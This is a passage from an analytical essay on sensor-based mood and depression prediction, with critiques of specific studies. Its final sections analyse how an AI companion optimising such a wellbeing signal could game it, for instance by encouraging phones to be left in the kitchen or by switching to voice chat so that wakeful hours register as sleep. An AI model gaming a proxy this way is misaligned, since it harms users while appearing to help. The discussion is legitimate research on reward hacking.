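Adding phone features to identity made almost no difference to the predictions. The model in the first row did respectably when its training data included the people it was tested on, but no better than guessing the average for people left out of training. As in the example with Ben's hours at home, the phone features seem to have helped largely by identifying each person.

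Phanord and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each student. When they pooled everyone's predictions, R² was between 22% and 54%, the best range in the study. But models fitted in the same way without phone features reached 16% to 50%, because pooled R² rises when predictions reflect that some students are usually happier than others. When the researchers instead averaged the R² values from each test set, the result was negative for all five ratings. This doesn't prove that phone data can't help predict an individual student's ratings, because the models had little data to learn from. After cleaning, 2,786 of 8,218 data points remained, about 116 per student, which is not much for a flexible model with 21 features.

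The results are more encouraging for people with depression. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues, 2026) studied adults with recurrent major depression, 11 of whom supplied enough data. Every evening for up to a year, participants rated two core symptoms, low mood and loss of interest, from 0 to 10. The researchers trained a separate model for each person on at least 60 days of data and tested it on the following month. The baseline was the person's average rating during the training period.

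A linear model beat the baseline for eight of the 11 people, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, beat it for a slightly different eight. The linear model reduced one participant's average error by 1.23 points on the 20-point scale, which could be useful, but the median reduction among the eight people it helped was only about 0.12 points.

Even these gains may overstate what sensing adds. The inputs included the date and the time since the study began, so a model could beat a fixed average by tracking a slow recovery, without using any phone data. The person's average over the past week or two would have been a better baseline. The test periods also overlapped, but the significance test treated them as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Some of the data was not passive, since participants recorded short voice samples every day.

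The researchers' preregistered plan required an R² of at least 30% and an average error below one point before they would analyse which sensors mattered. No participant's model met both conditions, so they replaced them with the test against the baseline. They disclose this change and say that beating the baseline does not make a prediction clinically useful.

### Momentary feelings without any self-report

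All these personal models require users to rate their mood first. Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, tried to detect mood without first collecting ratings from the user. They trained models on 195 people with moderate to severe depression and tested them on 50 others, using heart rate, activity, noise and sleep data from iPhones and Apple Watches. The task was to detect whether someone felt, for example, any sadness or none.

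The models did slightly better than chance for 12 of the 15 questions. The AUC was 0.59 for feeling energetic, 0.57 for sadness, 0.55 for stress and 0.54 for anxiety. These figures compare moments rather than people, and guessing would give 0.5. Keeping only the most extreme answers about sadness raised the AUC to 0.71, so the models separate very sad moments from moments without sadness considerably better than they detect milder feelings.

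The models failed on three questions, including happiness (AUC 0.51) and loneliness (AUC 0.52). This is a problem for AI companions because developers probably want to improve these two feelings most.

The successes are probably slightly exaggerated. For each question, Akre-Bhide and colleagues tried ten combinations of time window and features and reported the one that did best on the 50 test participants. Their confidence intervals reflect variation in the answers of those 50 people, but not the possibility that another 50 people would have given different results. Some of the signal may also come from stable differences between people. One of the most influential features was the watch's estimate of energy burned at rest, which differs between men and women, so the models may partly have been detecting sex.

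### The 80% result

The strongest result in favour of sensing is in *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Balliu, Douglas and colleagues, 2024). The study followed 183 students with mild to severe symptoms for up to 40 weeks and reported an R² of at least 80% for predictions up to three weeks ahead. *Blocking the Reflection* (2026), a review of digital models of patients, cites this figure as an example of high accuracy.

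The students each took a validated depression test a median of 13 times, with scores from 0 to 100. From the phone data, the researchers computed 1,325 features, many of which compared a student's recent behaviour with their own habits. They trained a separate model on the first 70% of each student's record and tested it on the rest. A single model for everyone explained less than 5% of the variance in depression scores, which supports their view that behaviour relates to mood differently in different people. Visiting more places than usual was associated with fewer symptoms for some students and more for others.

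"Three weeks ahead" means three weeks after the last depression score in the training set. The models used phone data from the period they were predicting, so they estimated current symptoms from current behaviour, which is what a companion would need, rather than forecasting future ones.

The bigger problem is that most of the scores the model had to predict were estimates rather than students' actual results. The phones produced data every day, but students took the test only about every ten days. Balliu and colleagues filled the gaps by drawing a smooth curve through each student's scores, and they took the daily values in the test period from this curve.

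Smoothing also removes the day-to-day changes that are hardest to predict. A setting called degrees of freedom controls how much the curve can bend, and the headline result used between two and four. With two, the curve is practically a straight line. If a student scores 30, 50, 50 and 30 on four tests, the best straight line is flat at 40. A model that predicts 40 every time matches that line perfectly but misses every real score by 10 points.

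Some information also leaks from the training scores into the test. The researchers rightly trained the models on curves fitted only to the training scores, but they fitted the test curve to the student's entire record, so the training scores helped shape the values the model had to predict. Because a smooth curve cannot change much in a week, the first weeks after training are especially easy to predict.

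Interpolation made a large difference to R², which over the whole test period was 66.4% with the smooth curve but 36.9% when the researchers carried each score forward unchanged until the next test. The lower figure could be too pessimistic, because a nine-day-old score may be out of date. Balliu and colleagues reasonably argue for smoothing because every test score contains some error, and a curve may be closer to a student's underlying state than any single score. A smooth curve might be enough for a clinician who wants to know whether a patient is slowly getting worse, but a companion that learns from what happened after last week's conversations needs the shorter changes that smoothing removes.

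R² overstates predictive accuracy here for two other reasons. The researchers calculated it as a squared correlation, so predictions that were always 20 points too high would not lower it. They also pooled all the students, and stable differences between students accounted for 42% of the variation in scores.

The baseline for each student used only a constant and the day of the study. Phone features raised R² by 7.1% over that, so the baseline's R² must already have been about 60%. Phone features also cut the average percentage error by 65.7%, but the baseline was poor. Its median error was about 40%, compared with 20% to 23% for the single model for everyone, which explained less than 5% of the variance. A rule that extends a student's early trend for months can become very inaccurate, and the student's plain average might have been much harder to beat.

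The personal models also beat this baseline when the researchers used only the actual test scores, so interpolation did not create the whole advantage. The study is decent evidence that phones can help track slow changes in some people's depression, but it does not establish that phone data can explain 80% of the changes in anyone's mood.

### Language models that read sensor data

A companion built on a language model could read the sensor data directly, without a separate prediction model. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models*. They used phone data collected from 215 Dartmouth College students between 2017 and 2022. They sorted scores on the PHQ-4, a four-item questionnaire on anxiety and depression, into normal, mild, moderate and severe. The models received one week of data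 and predicted the category at the end of the following week.

The researchers turned the data into text for the language models, GPT-4.1 and three sizes of Qwen3. They gave each feature a readable name with its unit, such as minutes of screen time, and arranged the days or weeks in a table. Some prompts contained only the table and the task, while others also included solved examples, statistics for each category or a description of typical patterns. They also fine-tuned some of the Qwen models on the task.

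The best result, a macro-F1 of 0.58, came from a transformer trained directly on the numbers. An F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model flags. Macro-F1 averages this score over the four categories, so severe weeks count as much as normal ones even though they make up only 4% of the data. A model that always predicted "normal" would score about 0.19. The language models generally did worse than both the neural networks and older methods such as decision trees. Solved examples in the prompt helped the language models more than fine-tuning did.

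Identity mattered a great deal here too. Feng and colleagues trained their models on each student's earliest records and tested them on the latest, so every student in the test set also appeared in the training set. Giving the neural networks each student's identity raised macro-F1 by more than 0.3. Since the best score was 0.58, this suggests that those networks scored below about 0.28 without it. The methods the researchers list do not include the obvious baseline of predicting that each student will stay in their most common category.

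The task is also only partly a forecast. The PHQ-4 covers the past two weeks, and the models used data from the first week, so half of the period they had to predict was already over.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may read tables of numbers much better, but that would not supply information the sensors never recorded. A companion might make better predictions by giving a language model the user's own words and earlier mood ratings along with the sensor data, but those predictions should then have to beat ones made from the ratings alone.

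## Tests on new people, new places and different social groups

A companion has to score users whose records weren't used to build its wellbeing signal. Researchers can simulate this by leaving some volunteers out of training, but volunteers in one study often share a campus, a season and a recording app. Predicting the mood of people at another university or in another year is harder. A signal that does reasonably well on average may also fail for older, poorer or rural users.

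### An early success and its follow-up

In *MoodScope*, LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues (2013) followed 32 iPhone users aged 18 to 29 for two months. Most were students and most lived in Beijing. They rated how pleasant and how active they felt several times a day on five-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each day. A linear model estimated each day's average from calls, texts, emails, apps, websites, locations and the averages of the two days before. A prediction counted as correct if it was within half a point.

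| Prediction of how pleasant the day was | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the same person | 93% |
| The person's average | 73% |
| Model without phone features | 70% |
| Model trained on the other participants | 66% |

The study is well known for the 93%, but a new user would get the 66% in the last row. That is worse than predicting the person's average rating, although the average requires ratings that a new user has not yet given. The test was also fairly easy, because 78% of all ratings were either "neutral" or "pleased", which are adjacent on the scale.

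LiKamWa and colleagues also tried a compromise for new users, a model trained on everyone's data that gave extra weight to the user's own. After ten days it was right 72% of the time, compared with 40% for a model trained only on the user's data from those ten days. This is a real improvement for new users, but it only makes the model as accurate as guessing the person's average every time.

The 93% may also be inflated by the way features were chosen. The researchers had 128 candidate features and about 60 days of data per person. They added features one at a time until the error stopped falling, which left about 16 per person. In this type of regression, an extra feature never increases the error on the days used to fit the model, so they were presumably tracking the error on left-out days, the same error they reported. With so many candidates, some features will match the left-out days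 by luck.

In *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood*, Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016) repeated the study with 27 Dutch students over six weeks. Their personal models predicted 76% of the daily pleasantness ratings correctly, compared with 85% when each student's average was used as the prediction. On a ten-point mood question, the models were right 55% to 57% of the time and the average 62%. The models improved a little as data accumulated, but did not match the average within the six weeks.

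Asselbergs and colleagues list several possible reasons for the different result. They had fewer days of data, no location, email or browsing records, and a student sample from another culture. They also excluded applicants with severe depressive symptoms, though this affected only four people. I would add their testing method. They appear to have chosen the features again for each test day without using that day's data, which removes the advantage of chance matches.

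That difference could explain much of the gap between the two studies. Asselbergs and colleagues conclude that predicting the average of past ratings is enough for students like theirs.

### From 57 students to 5,262 app users

Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, compared two groups who used the same Android mood-tracking app, MindDoc: 57 students at one American university and 5,262 users from across the United States. They computed 170 features from two weeks of each person's location data. They then tested whether a model could use these features to distinguish people whose answers to symptom questions in the app indicated at least mild depression from everyone else.

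| Data given to the model | AUC, students | AUC, US users |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Step counts | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Demographics, such as age and gender | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| All of these | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Müller and colleagues trained and tested a separate model in each group, so this result doesn't show a model trained on students failing on the general population. The model for US users was trained on data from thousands of people and still did slightly worse than one that used only their demographics. More data of the same type is therefore unlikely to help much.

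The 0.82 is much less certain than the 0.57. If about half of the 57 students were depressed, a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.71 to 0.93. Adding more features reduced the AUC to 0.72, which suggests the model was fitting noise. The student data also came from spring 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting campus life, whereas data collection from the other users ended that February.

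Müller and colleagues suggest instead that students at one university have similar timetables and places to go, so unusual movement is more informative. If so, separate models for similar people should recover some of the lost accuracy. They tried this for groups defined by gender, age, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation and urban or rural residence, and for pairs of these characteristics, such as women aged 16 to 25. The separate models had an average AUC of 0.52, and the best reached only 0.65. It also did not help to group people by how they moved around or to keep only those with the most location records.

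Grouping people worked better in a smaller study. In *Cluster-based Approach to Improve Affect Recognition from Passively Sensed Data*, Ameko, Cai and colleagues (2018) sorted 65 students by their behaviour and social anxiety, and trained a model for each group. The best grouping reduced the typical error of one type of model from about 22 points to about 20 on a 100-point scale of negative feelings. Predictions for small groups tended to be either very good or very bad, so the gain might not hold in another sample.

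Müller and colleagues also checked whether the model for all US users worked worse for minorities. Across nearly 200 overlapping groups, they found no relation between a group's size and the model's accuracy, and accuracy was not consistently lower for particular ethnicities, sexual orientations or education levels. But rural users appeared repeatedly among the groups with the lowest AUC. These results are only mildly reassuring, because the model barely beat guessing overall and so had little room to do worse for any group. The researchers did not look at income.

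### Another university, another year

*GLOBEM*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), tests the same methods on four datasets of phone and wearable records from 534 students at two American universities, collected in the spring terms of 2018 and 2019. The task was to detect whether a student reported at least mild symptoms, either in a given week or at the end of term.

They first rebuilt nine published algorithms, including two of their own, and retrained each one on each dataset. Accuracy on students left out of training averaged 18.9 percentage points below the published results. The method that Saeb and colleagues published in 2015 fell from 79% to 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the nine fell from 82% to 75% at the end of term, but was only 59% accurate for weekly symptoms.

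Part of the drop comes from missing data. The universities had not all recorded the same data, so the researchers had to leave out some inputs, such as calls and Bluetooth contacts. This accounts for about 7 points of the drop for the team's own two methods. But some of the other methods had all their original inputs and still lost more than 20 points. Xu and colleagues suspect that the designers of those methods had tuned the features to one group of participants.

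The next test, which matters most for a companion, required models trained on some datasets to predict weekly symptoms in another. Besides the nine depression algorithms, the researchers tried eight general techniques for making models carry over to new data, most of them developed for images or text. They also designed their own method, Reorder, which shuffles four weeks of a student's records and trains the model to restore the right order while it learns to detect depression. They hoped the model would pick up routines common to most people.

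| Test | Best existing method, AUC | Reorder, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Train on three datasets, test on the fourth | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Train at one university, test at the other | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Train on one year, test on the other | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Same students, other year | 0.61 | 0.62 |

These results are poor, and picking the best of many methods after seeing the test results makes the middle column look slightly better than it should. Xu and colleagues say that even Reorder is far from ready for use.

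The failure occurred even though, on average, depressed students in all four datasets slept less, woke more often, unlocked their phones more and spent more time at home. These relations are too weak to classify a particular student.

Xu and colleagues conclude that differences between individuals are the main obstacle, more than differences between universities or years. As part of their evidence, they tested whether a simple model could identify which of the 534 students a record came from. Given ten records per student, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Expressing each feature relative to the student's own usual level reduced this to 51%, so much identifying information remained.

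They also cite the last row of the table, where models did better on students who were already in the training data. But, as with Ben's hours at home, the model may be identifying individual students and predicting depression for those who tended to be depressed the year before. Only 81 students took part in both years, so the figure is also imprecise.

A change in circumstances can make a signal less accurate even when the users stay the same. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes data from 497 students at one of these universities, collected from 2018 to 2021. Daily steps fell by nearly half when the pandemic began, but the share of students with at least mild depression on the end-of-term questionnaire stayed near 40%, varying by about 3 points from year to year. A signal that relied heavily on steps would have indicated a large rise in depression that the questionnaire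 did not show.

### Combining data from several places

If models fail in new places because they were trained on data from only one, training them on data from several might help. Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, tested this with two very different groups, 61 people with schizophrenia or related disorders and 48 university students. The groups came from separate studies, and the only suitable questions put to both were about sleep quality and stress, so the results do not cover depression or happiness.

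The researchers trained models with 432 combinations of settings, using either one study or both, and tested them on people left out of training. For stress among the patients, 86 combinations beat the training average when trained on both studies, compared with 28 when trained on one. For the patients' sleep quality, the numbers were 67 and 24. Combining the data therefore made it easier to find a model that worked, but the lowest errors were similar either way. Even in the most favourable case, four out of five combinations failed to beat the training average, which is a weaker baseline than the person's own average.

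Combining the studies helped most when it made the training data more similar to the new person's behaviour. However, training only on the people who behaved most like the new person usually increased the error. People with similar phone records did not necessarily have similar feelings. Adler and colleagues tested their models on new people from the same two studies, not on a third study, so their result does not contradict *GLOBEM*.

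Pooling data from groups with different rates of depression can also make a model look better than it is. Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues, in *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study*, used Garmin watches to study 187 students in the Netherlands and 95 outpatients at a German clinic. Their model detected PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more with an AUC of 0.82. But 86% of the outpatients and only 25% of the students scored that high, so group membership alone gave an AUC of 0.78.

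Adding the watch data to group membership raised the AUC to 0.85, which suggests that the watches provided some information beyond group membership. It is impossible to say how much of the 0.82 comes from distinguishing students from patients. Training on one group and testing on the other would be the obvious check, but Hehlmann and colleagues could not do this properly because so few outpatients were below the cut-off.

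### Ranking bias

In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) asked why accuracy falls in large, varied samples. They used 16 weeks of data on location, phone use and estimated sleep from 650 American adults, and 46% of the PHQ-8 results were 10 or more. The AUC for people left out of training was 0.55, close to the result from Müller and colleagues.

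An overall AUC compares depressed people with non-depressed people from the whole sample, including people from different social groups. Ranking bias occurs when a model places members of one group too high or too low relative to everyone else. Suppose a model treats heavy phone use as a sign of depression, and younger people use their phones more. With invented risk scores, the result might be:

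| | Not depressed | Depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Younger | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Within each age group, every depressed person scores higher than every non-depressed person, so the AUC is 1.00 in both groups. If the four cells contain equal numbers of people, a random pair of one depressed and one non-depressed person is equally likely to be any of the four combinations of ages. The model ranks three of these correctly. It fails when the depressed person is older and the other person is younger, because the depressed person scores 0.4 and the other scores 0.6. The AUC for the whole sample is therefore 0.75.

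Checking accuracy within each group, as Müller and colleagues did, cannot reveal this problem. Adler and colleagues therefore compared each group's depressed members with non-depressed people outside the group, and its non-depressed members with depressed people outside it. When the depressed person had a job and the non-depressed person did not, the model ranked them correctly only 43% of the time. When it compared non-depressed unemployed people with depressed people from other groups, it ranked them correctly only 38% of the time.

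The model also did badly within some groups. The AUC was 0.46 for people with family incomes below $20,000, 0.46 for the unemployed and 0.45 for the uninsured, all below the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the lowest income group had only 98 people and the uninsured group 43. A rough calculation that counts each person once gives margins of error of about 0.12 for the first and 0.18 for the second. It is therefore safer to conclude that the model has not been shown to detect depression in these groups than that it does worse than guessing.

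This could be hard to notice from the overall result. Depression is more common among people with low incomes, so a model that picks up signs of poverty can do better than guessing across the whole population, but it would not help identify which poor people are depressed.

### When the same behaviour has opposite meanings

Adler and colleagues traced part of the problem to behaviours whose relationship to depression differs between groups. In the table, a negative number means people who show more of the behaviour are less likely to be depressed, and a positive number means they are more likely to be.

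| Behaviour | Negative relation | Positive relation |
|---|---|---|
| Regular 24-hour movement | Employed: −0.16 | On disability: 0.44 |
| Location entropy | Income $60,000 to $99,999: −0.34 | Income below $20,000: 0.35 |
| Time in transit | Insured: −0.15 | Uninsured: 0.32 |
| Morning phone use | Aged 18 to 25: −0.77 | Aged 65 to 74: 0.60 |

In logistic regressions on standardized features, a one-standard-deviation increase in location entropy is associated with 29% lower odds of depression in the middle-income group and 42% higher odds in the lowest-income group. A model that uses only phone data has to give people with identical data the same score, whichever group they belong to.

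Adler and colleagues suggest that people with little money may travel for stressful reasons, such as visiting offices to get government payments. The study ran from 2019 to 2021, when many low-paid workers had to travel to jobs that exposed them to Covid-19, so the reversals might be weaker in normal times. Some may also be due to chance, because the researchers compared many behaviours across many groups, and only 22 participants were aged 65 to 74. But the three movement measures point in the same direction, so chance is a less convincing explanation for all of them.

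Giving the model people's demographics is a limited remedy. Müller and colleagues gained only 0.03 in AUC by adding demographics and step counts to location data, and their separate models showed that the same behaviour can mean different things even among people of similar age or income.

Training on the user's own data looks more promising. Adler and colleagues cite work on personal models, including a 2023 study by Meegahapola and colleagues of college students in eight countries. When Adler and colleagues tried personalization on their own dataset, the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.68. But repeating each person's first PHQ-8 questionnaire result for all later dates gave an AUC above 0.80, so at least in this study, personalization did not make the phone sensors worth using on their own.

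### Who is missing from the samples

Most of this evidence comes from young people. Only 11% of the US users in Müller and colleagues' study were over 35, and only 25 of the 650 adults in the 2024 study by Adler and colleagues were 65 or older. The 2024 study also included few uninsured people, and 82% of its participants were white. Participants in Müller and colleagues' larger sample had chosen to download a mood-tracking app, and 69% were women. Neither study provides much evidence about retired men who have never thought of tracking their mood.

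Both also included only Android phones, which matters because Android phones and iPhones record location differently. *Cross-platform Prediction of Depression Treatment Outcome Using Location Sensory Data on Smartphones* (Sahoo, Shende and colleagues, 2025) used an app that saved a location every ten minutes on Android. Apple does not allow apps to schedule this, so on iPhones the app had to wait until the user had moved a certain distance. Someone who stayed at home all afternoon would therefore produce a series of readings on an Android phone and possibly none on an iPhone.

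With GPS alone, 34% of weekly records from Android phones had enough data for analysis, compared with only 11% from iPhones. Adding the locations of Wi-Fi networks raised both figures to roughly 75%. Sahoo and colleagues then converted the two types of data to a common scale, which improved their predictions of whether patients were responding to treatment. Developers can therefore correct for some of the differences between phones, but if they ignore them, they could misread the effects of a user switching phones as a change in mood.

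Researchers also exclude many participants because of missing data. Müller and colleagues excluded 36% of their American app users for having too few location records. Adler and colleagues dropped 31% of their participants for missing questionnaires. Hehlmann and colleagues required usable watch data on at least half of the days, which excluded many people, particularly patients. If people stop charging or wearing a device when they feel worse, the published accuracy applies mainly to people coping well enough to keep using it.

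Some studies deliberately exclude unwell people. Asselbergs and colleagues turned away applicants with severe depressive symptoms, and Adler and colleagues excluded people with bipolar or psychotic disorders from their 2024 study. There can be good ethical and practical reasons for this, but people with these conditions will use an AI companion that is available to the public.

### What a misranked score would reward

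How much ranking bias matters depends on how the developer uses the score. A developer might train the companion mainly on conversations with users whose predicted PHQ-8 score is 10 or more. A depressed user with a job might fall below that cut-off because their phone records resemble those of healthy employed people. The companion would then learn little from the conversations in which that user needed help. It might also repeatedly encourage an unemployed user who feels fine to change a daily routine that suits them.

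Rewarding the change in each user's score avoids some of this, because a constant error, such as placing every older user three points too low, cancels out. The error remains if the relation between a signal and the score is reversed for some users. The hypothetical companion described earlier takes 0.3 points off the predicted score for each daily hour away from home. If a user loses their insurance and spends two more hours a day travelling between clinics and benefit offices, the predicted score falls by 0.6 and the companion earns a reward.

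Adler and colleagues found these reversals by comparing different people, so they may not hold when a low-income user's own routine changes. Without repeated questionnaires from such users, the reward might have the wrong sign for part of the user base and nobody would know.

Averaging makes this harder to spot. Developers usually train one companion for everyone, and in a user base like the 2024 sample, 93% of people would have insurance. If encouragement to go out improves the signal for most of them, training will make the companion encourage all users more often. Uninsured users are too few to change the average much, and if their scores also fall when they travel more, their data will count as further evidence of success.

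If the developer leaves users without usable sensor data out of training, the companion learns only from everyone else. If the developer fills the gaps with each user's usual values, those users' scores barely move, and the companion gets almost no reward for helping them. And if users whose mood is getting worse stop charging their phones, they will disappear from the data and the average score of the remaining users will improve.

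## Theory of maximizing an imperfect signal

A weak or biased signal causes problems even when a developer only records it. Optimizing the signal adds another problem, because raising it can break its relation to wellbeing. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

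| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example for a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also means choosing favourable errors | The best-scoring advice happens to make people leave their phones in another room |
| Extremal | Scores leave the range in which the relation held | The companion encourages 11 hours of sleep |
| Causal | An intervention changes the measure without changing what it used to reflect | A depressed user goes out more but feels no better |
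| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | A user hides the phone in a drawer to stop reminders about screen time |

### Choosing the best of 100 actions

Suppose the companion can choose among 100 actions, such as suggesting an evening walk or asking about work. Each action changes the signal by

S = W + G

where W is its effect on wellbeing and G is its direct effect on the signal, which bypasses wellbeing. Getting a user to charge the phone in the kitchen has a large G and a W of about zero. A positive S means an improvement, which in our example is a fall in the predicted PHQ-8 score. Assume that W and G are independent and normally distributed across actions with a mean of zero, and that W has a variance of 1. The developer knows S for every action but not W or G, and picks the action with the highest S.

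Let G have a variance of 3. The variances of independent quantities add up, so S has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The largest of 100 random draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the chosen action improves the signal by about 2.51 × 2 = 5.0. Its effect on wellbeing follows from the average W among actions with a given S, which for normal variables is

average W = S × Var(W) / Var(S)

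Wellbeing therefore improves by 5.0 × 1/4 = 1.25. If G has a variance of 15 instead, S has a standard deviation of 4. The signal then improves by about 10.0, but wellbeing improves by only 10.0 × 1/16, or about 0.63.

| Variance of G | Correlation of S and W | Signal gain | Wellbeing gain | Chance that the chosen action lowers wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 8% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 10.0 | 0.63 | 26% |

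The companion improves the second signal more than the first, but optimizing the second yields half the benefit. A developer who chose between them by how much each improved would therefore pick the worse signal.

More data would not solve this. An A/B test with a million users can measure S very precisely, but G is a real effect on the signal, so it does not average out like sampling error.

Choosing from more options improves wellbeing a little. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a general version of the calculation, in which the signal gain from N options grows roughly like √(2 ln N), while the genuine share of that gain stays fixed at the square of the correlation between signal and wellbeing. With 10,000 actions and a variance of 3, the signal improves by about 7.7 and wellbeing by 1.9. In this model, harder selection wastes a lot of effort but still does some good on average.

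*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. Here, the correction is to divide every score by 4 or 16. That makes the forecast unbiased, but it doesn't change which action ranks first, so the companion does the same thing. The correction only helps if the developer knows that some types of action have larger direct effects than others and discounts those more heavily. To learn this, the developer has to ask users how they feel.

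We can't determine the correlation between S and W from the studies described so far. Sun and colleagues found a within-person correlation of −0.14 between steps and depression, but that describes how the two vary together when nobody is intervening. If the effects of a companion's actions had a correlation of 0.14, the best of 100 actions would improve wellbeing by about 0.35. The true figure could be higher or even negative.

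### A predictor need not be a lever

In the hypothetical companion's signal, the weight of 0.3 points per hour away from home describes how scores differ between people who go out more and people who go out less. But the companion needs an estimate of how much Anna's depression would change if it persuaded her to go out for another hour.

Mood affects time at home, and a back injury affects both. Time at home may also affect mood, but the two would be correlated even if it didn't. The signal depends directly on sleep, time away from home and screen time, but not directly on mood.

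The companion adds its own arrows. Its advice can change behaviour, its conversation can change mood, and the phone records the time spent chatting. If a user starts talking to the companion at home for an hour every evening instead of visiting a friend, screen time rises by an hour and time away from home falls by an hour. These changes add 0.6 and 0.3 points, so the predicted score gets worse by 0.9 however much the conversation helps.

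This penalty may discourage companions from taking over people's evenings, but training can also reduce it in other ways. Suppose a user chats with the companion in bed from midnight to 1 a.m. If they type, the phone records screen use. If they talk with the screen off, a phone that infers sleep from inactivity counts the hour as sleep. Switching from typing to voice improves the predicted score by 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points, although the user is awake either way. The developer could exclude the companion's own screen time from the signal, but that would reduce the penalty for an evening of chatting.

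Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three ways in which an intervention can break the relation between a goal and a metric.

- In metric manipulation, the intervention sets the metric and leaves everything else alone, as when the phone spends the night in the kitchen.
- The intervention can also act on an intermediary. If low mood keeps Anna at home and the companion talks her into going out anyway, her time away stops reflecting her mood.
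- A third possibility is to act on a shared cause. Helping an unemployed user find a job may improve both mood and time away from home. This is a good outcome, but once most users have jobs, the remaining differences in time away may reveal little about who is depressed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a simple hypothetical parallel in language models, where longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are longer. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and training a language model against it produces longer answers that are no more informative.

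Changing people's sleep or exercise may still improve their wellbeing, but showing this takes a randomized trial, because a prediction study cannot establish causation even with perfect sensors and millions of participants.

### The surrogate paradox

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades, because trials often use a marker, called a surrogate, in place of an outcome that takes years to observe. Patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had reason to hope that suppressing these beats would save lives. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial describes a test of this idea. Researchers gave patients one of three drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats it suppressed to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

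After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The death rate was about 2.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The drugs killed some patients even though they had improved the marker, which was a real warning sign in these patients.

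A later analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found no difference between the groups in non-fatal problems such as fainting, angina and repeat heart attacks. Monitoring those problems as a safety check would therefore have missed the harm. The researchers also could not explain the extra deaths. Similarly, if a developer adds a few more sensed measures as a safeguard, the harm may not appear in any of them.

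Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, call this kind of result a surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, improving the surrogate is good for patients, and yet the treatment harms them. It can happen even if the surrogate is a real lever. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which discusses markers used in cancer trials, explains that a treatment may also affect survival directly. For a companion the sum might be

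total effect = benefit of going out (+0.5) + effect of constant nagging (−0.8) = −0.3

with invented numbers. The signal would include the walks but not the nagging.

The paradox can also arise without any direct harm. Suppose an extra hour out improves wellbeing by 1 point for eight users out of ten and lowers it by 1 point for the other two, so going out helps on average. If the companion persuades only those two, average time away rises and average wellbeing falls. This is a realistic concern because movement had the opposite relation to depression for some users in the study by Adler and colleagues.

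Statisticians have tried to estimate how likely the paradox is in a new trial that measures only the surrogate. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) uses one earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and allows the relation between them to differ in the new trial. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) extends this method to several earlier studies and applies it to schizophrenia trials. A companion developer could do the same, but would first need trials of similar companions that both recorded phone data and asked people how they felt.

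### What the sensors leave out

Even a perfect measure of sleep and activity leaves out friendship and a sense of purpose. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an optimizer that pursues only some of the things a person cares about. In their model, all of these things are good, but they compete for limited resources.

The paper's example is a content recommender, but the same arithmetic works for a companion. Suppose wellbeing is the sum of four parts: sleep, physical activity, friendship and purpose. The phone senses only the first two. No part can be negative, and because the user's time and energy are limited, the squares of the four parts can add up to at most 100. The companion maximizes the two sensed parts.

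| Stage | Each sensed part | Each unsensed part | Signal | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Best point | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Further optimization | 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| Signal at its maximum | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Maximizing the signal works well at first, because the user was neglecting sleep and exercise. Wellbeing peaks at 20, then falls as the companion takes time away from friends to increase what it can measure. Wellbeing drops below its starting point once the sensed parts pass about 6.7, but the signal improves throughout.

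The general theorem assumes that wellbeing and resource use both increase continuously with every part, that the optimizer pursues the proxy to its limit, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under these assumptions, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes wellbeing down to any given level, however low, provided that at least one neglected part can fall far enough. In the table, wellbeing stops falling at 14.1 because friendship and purpose cannot go below zero.

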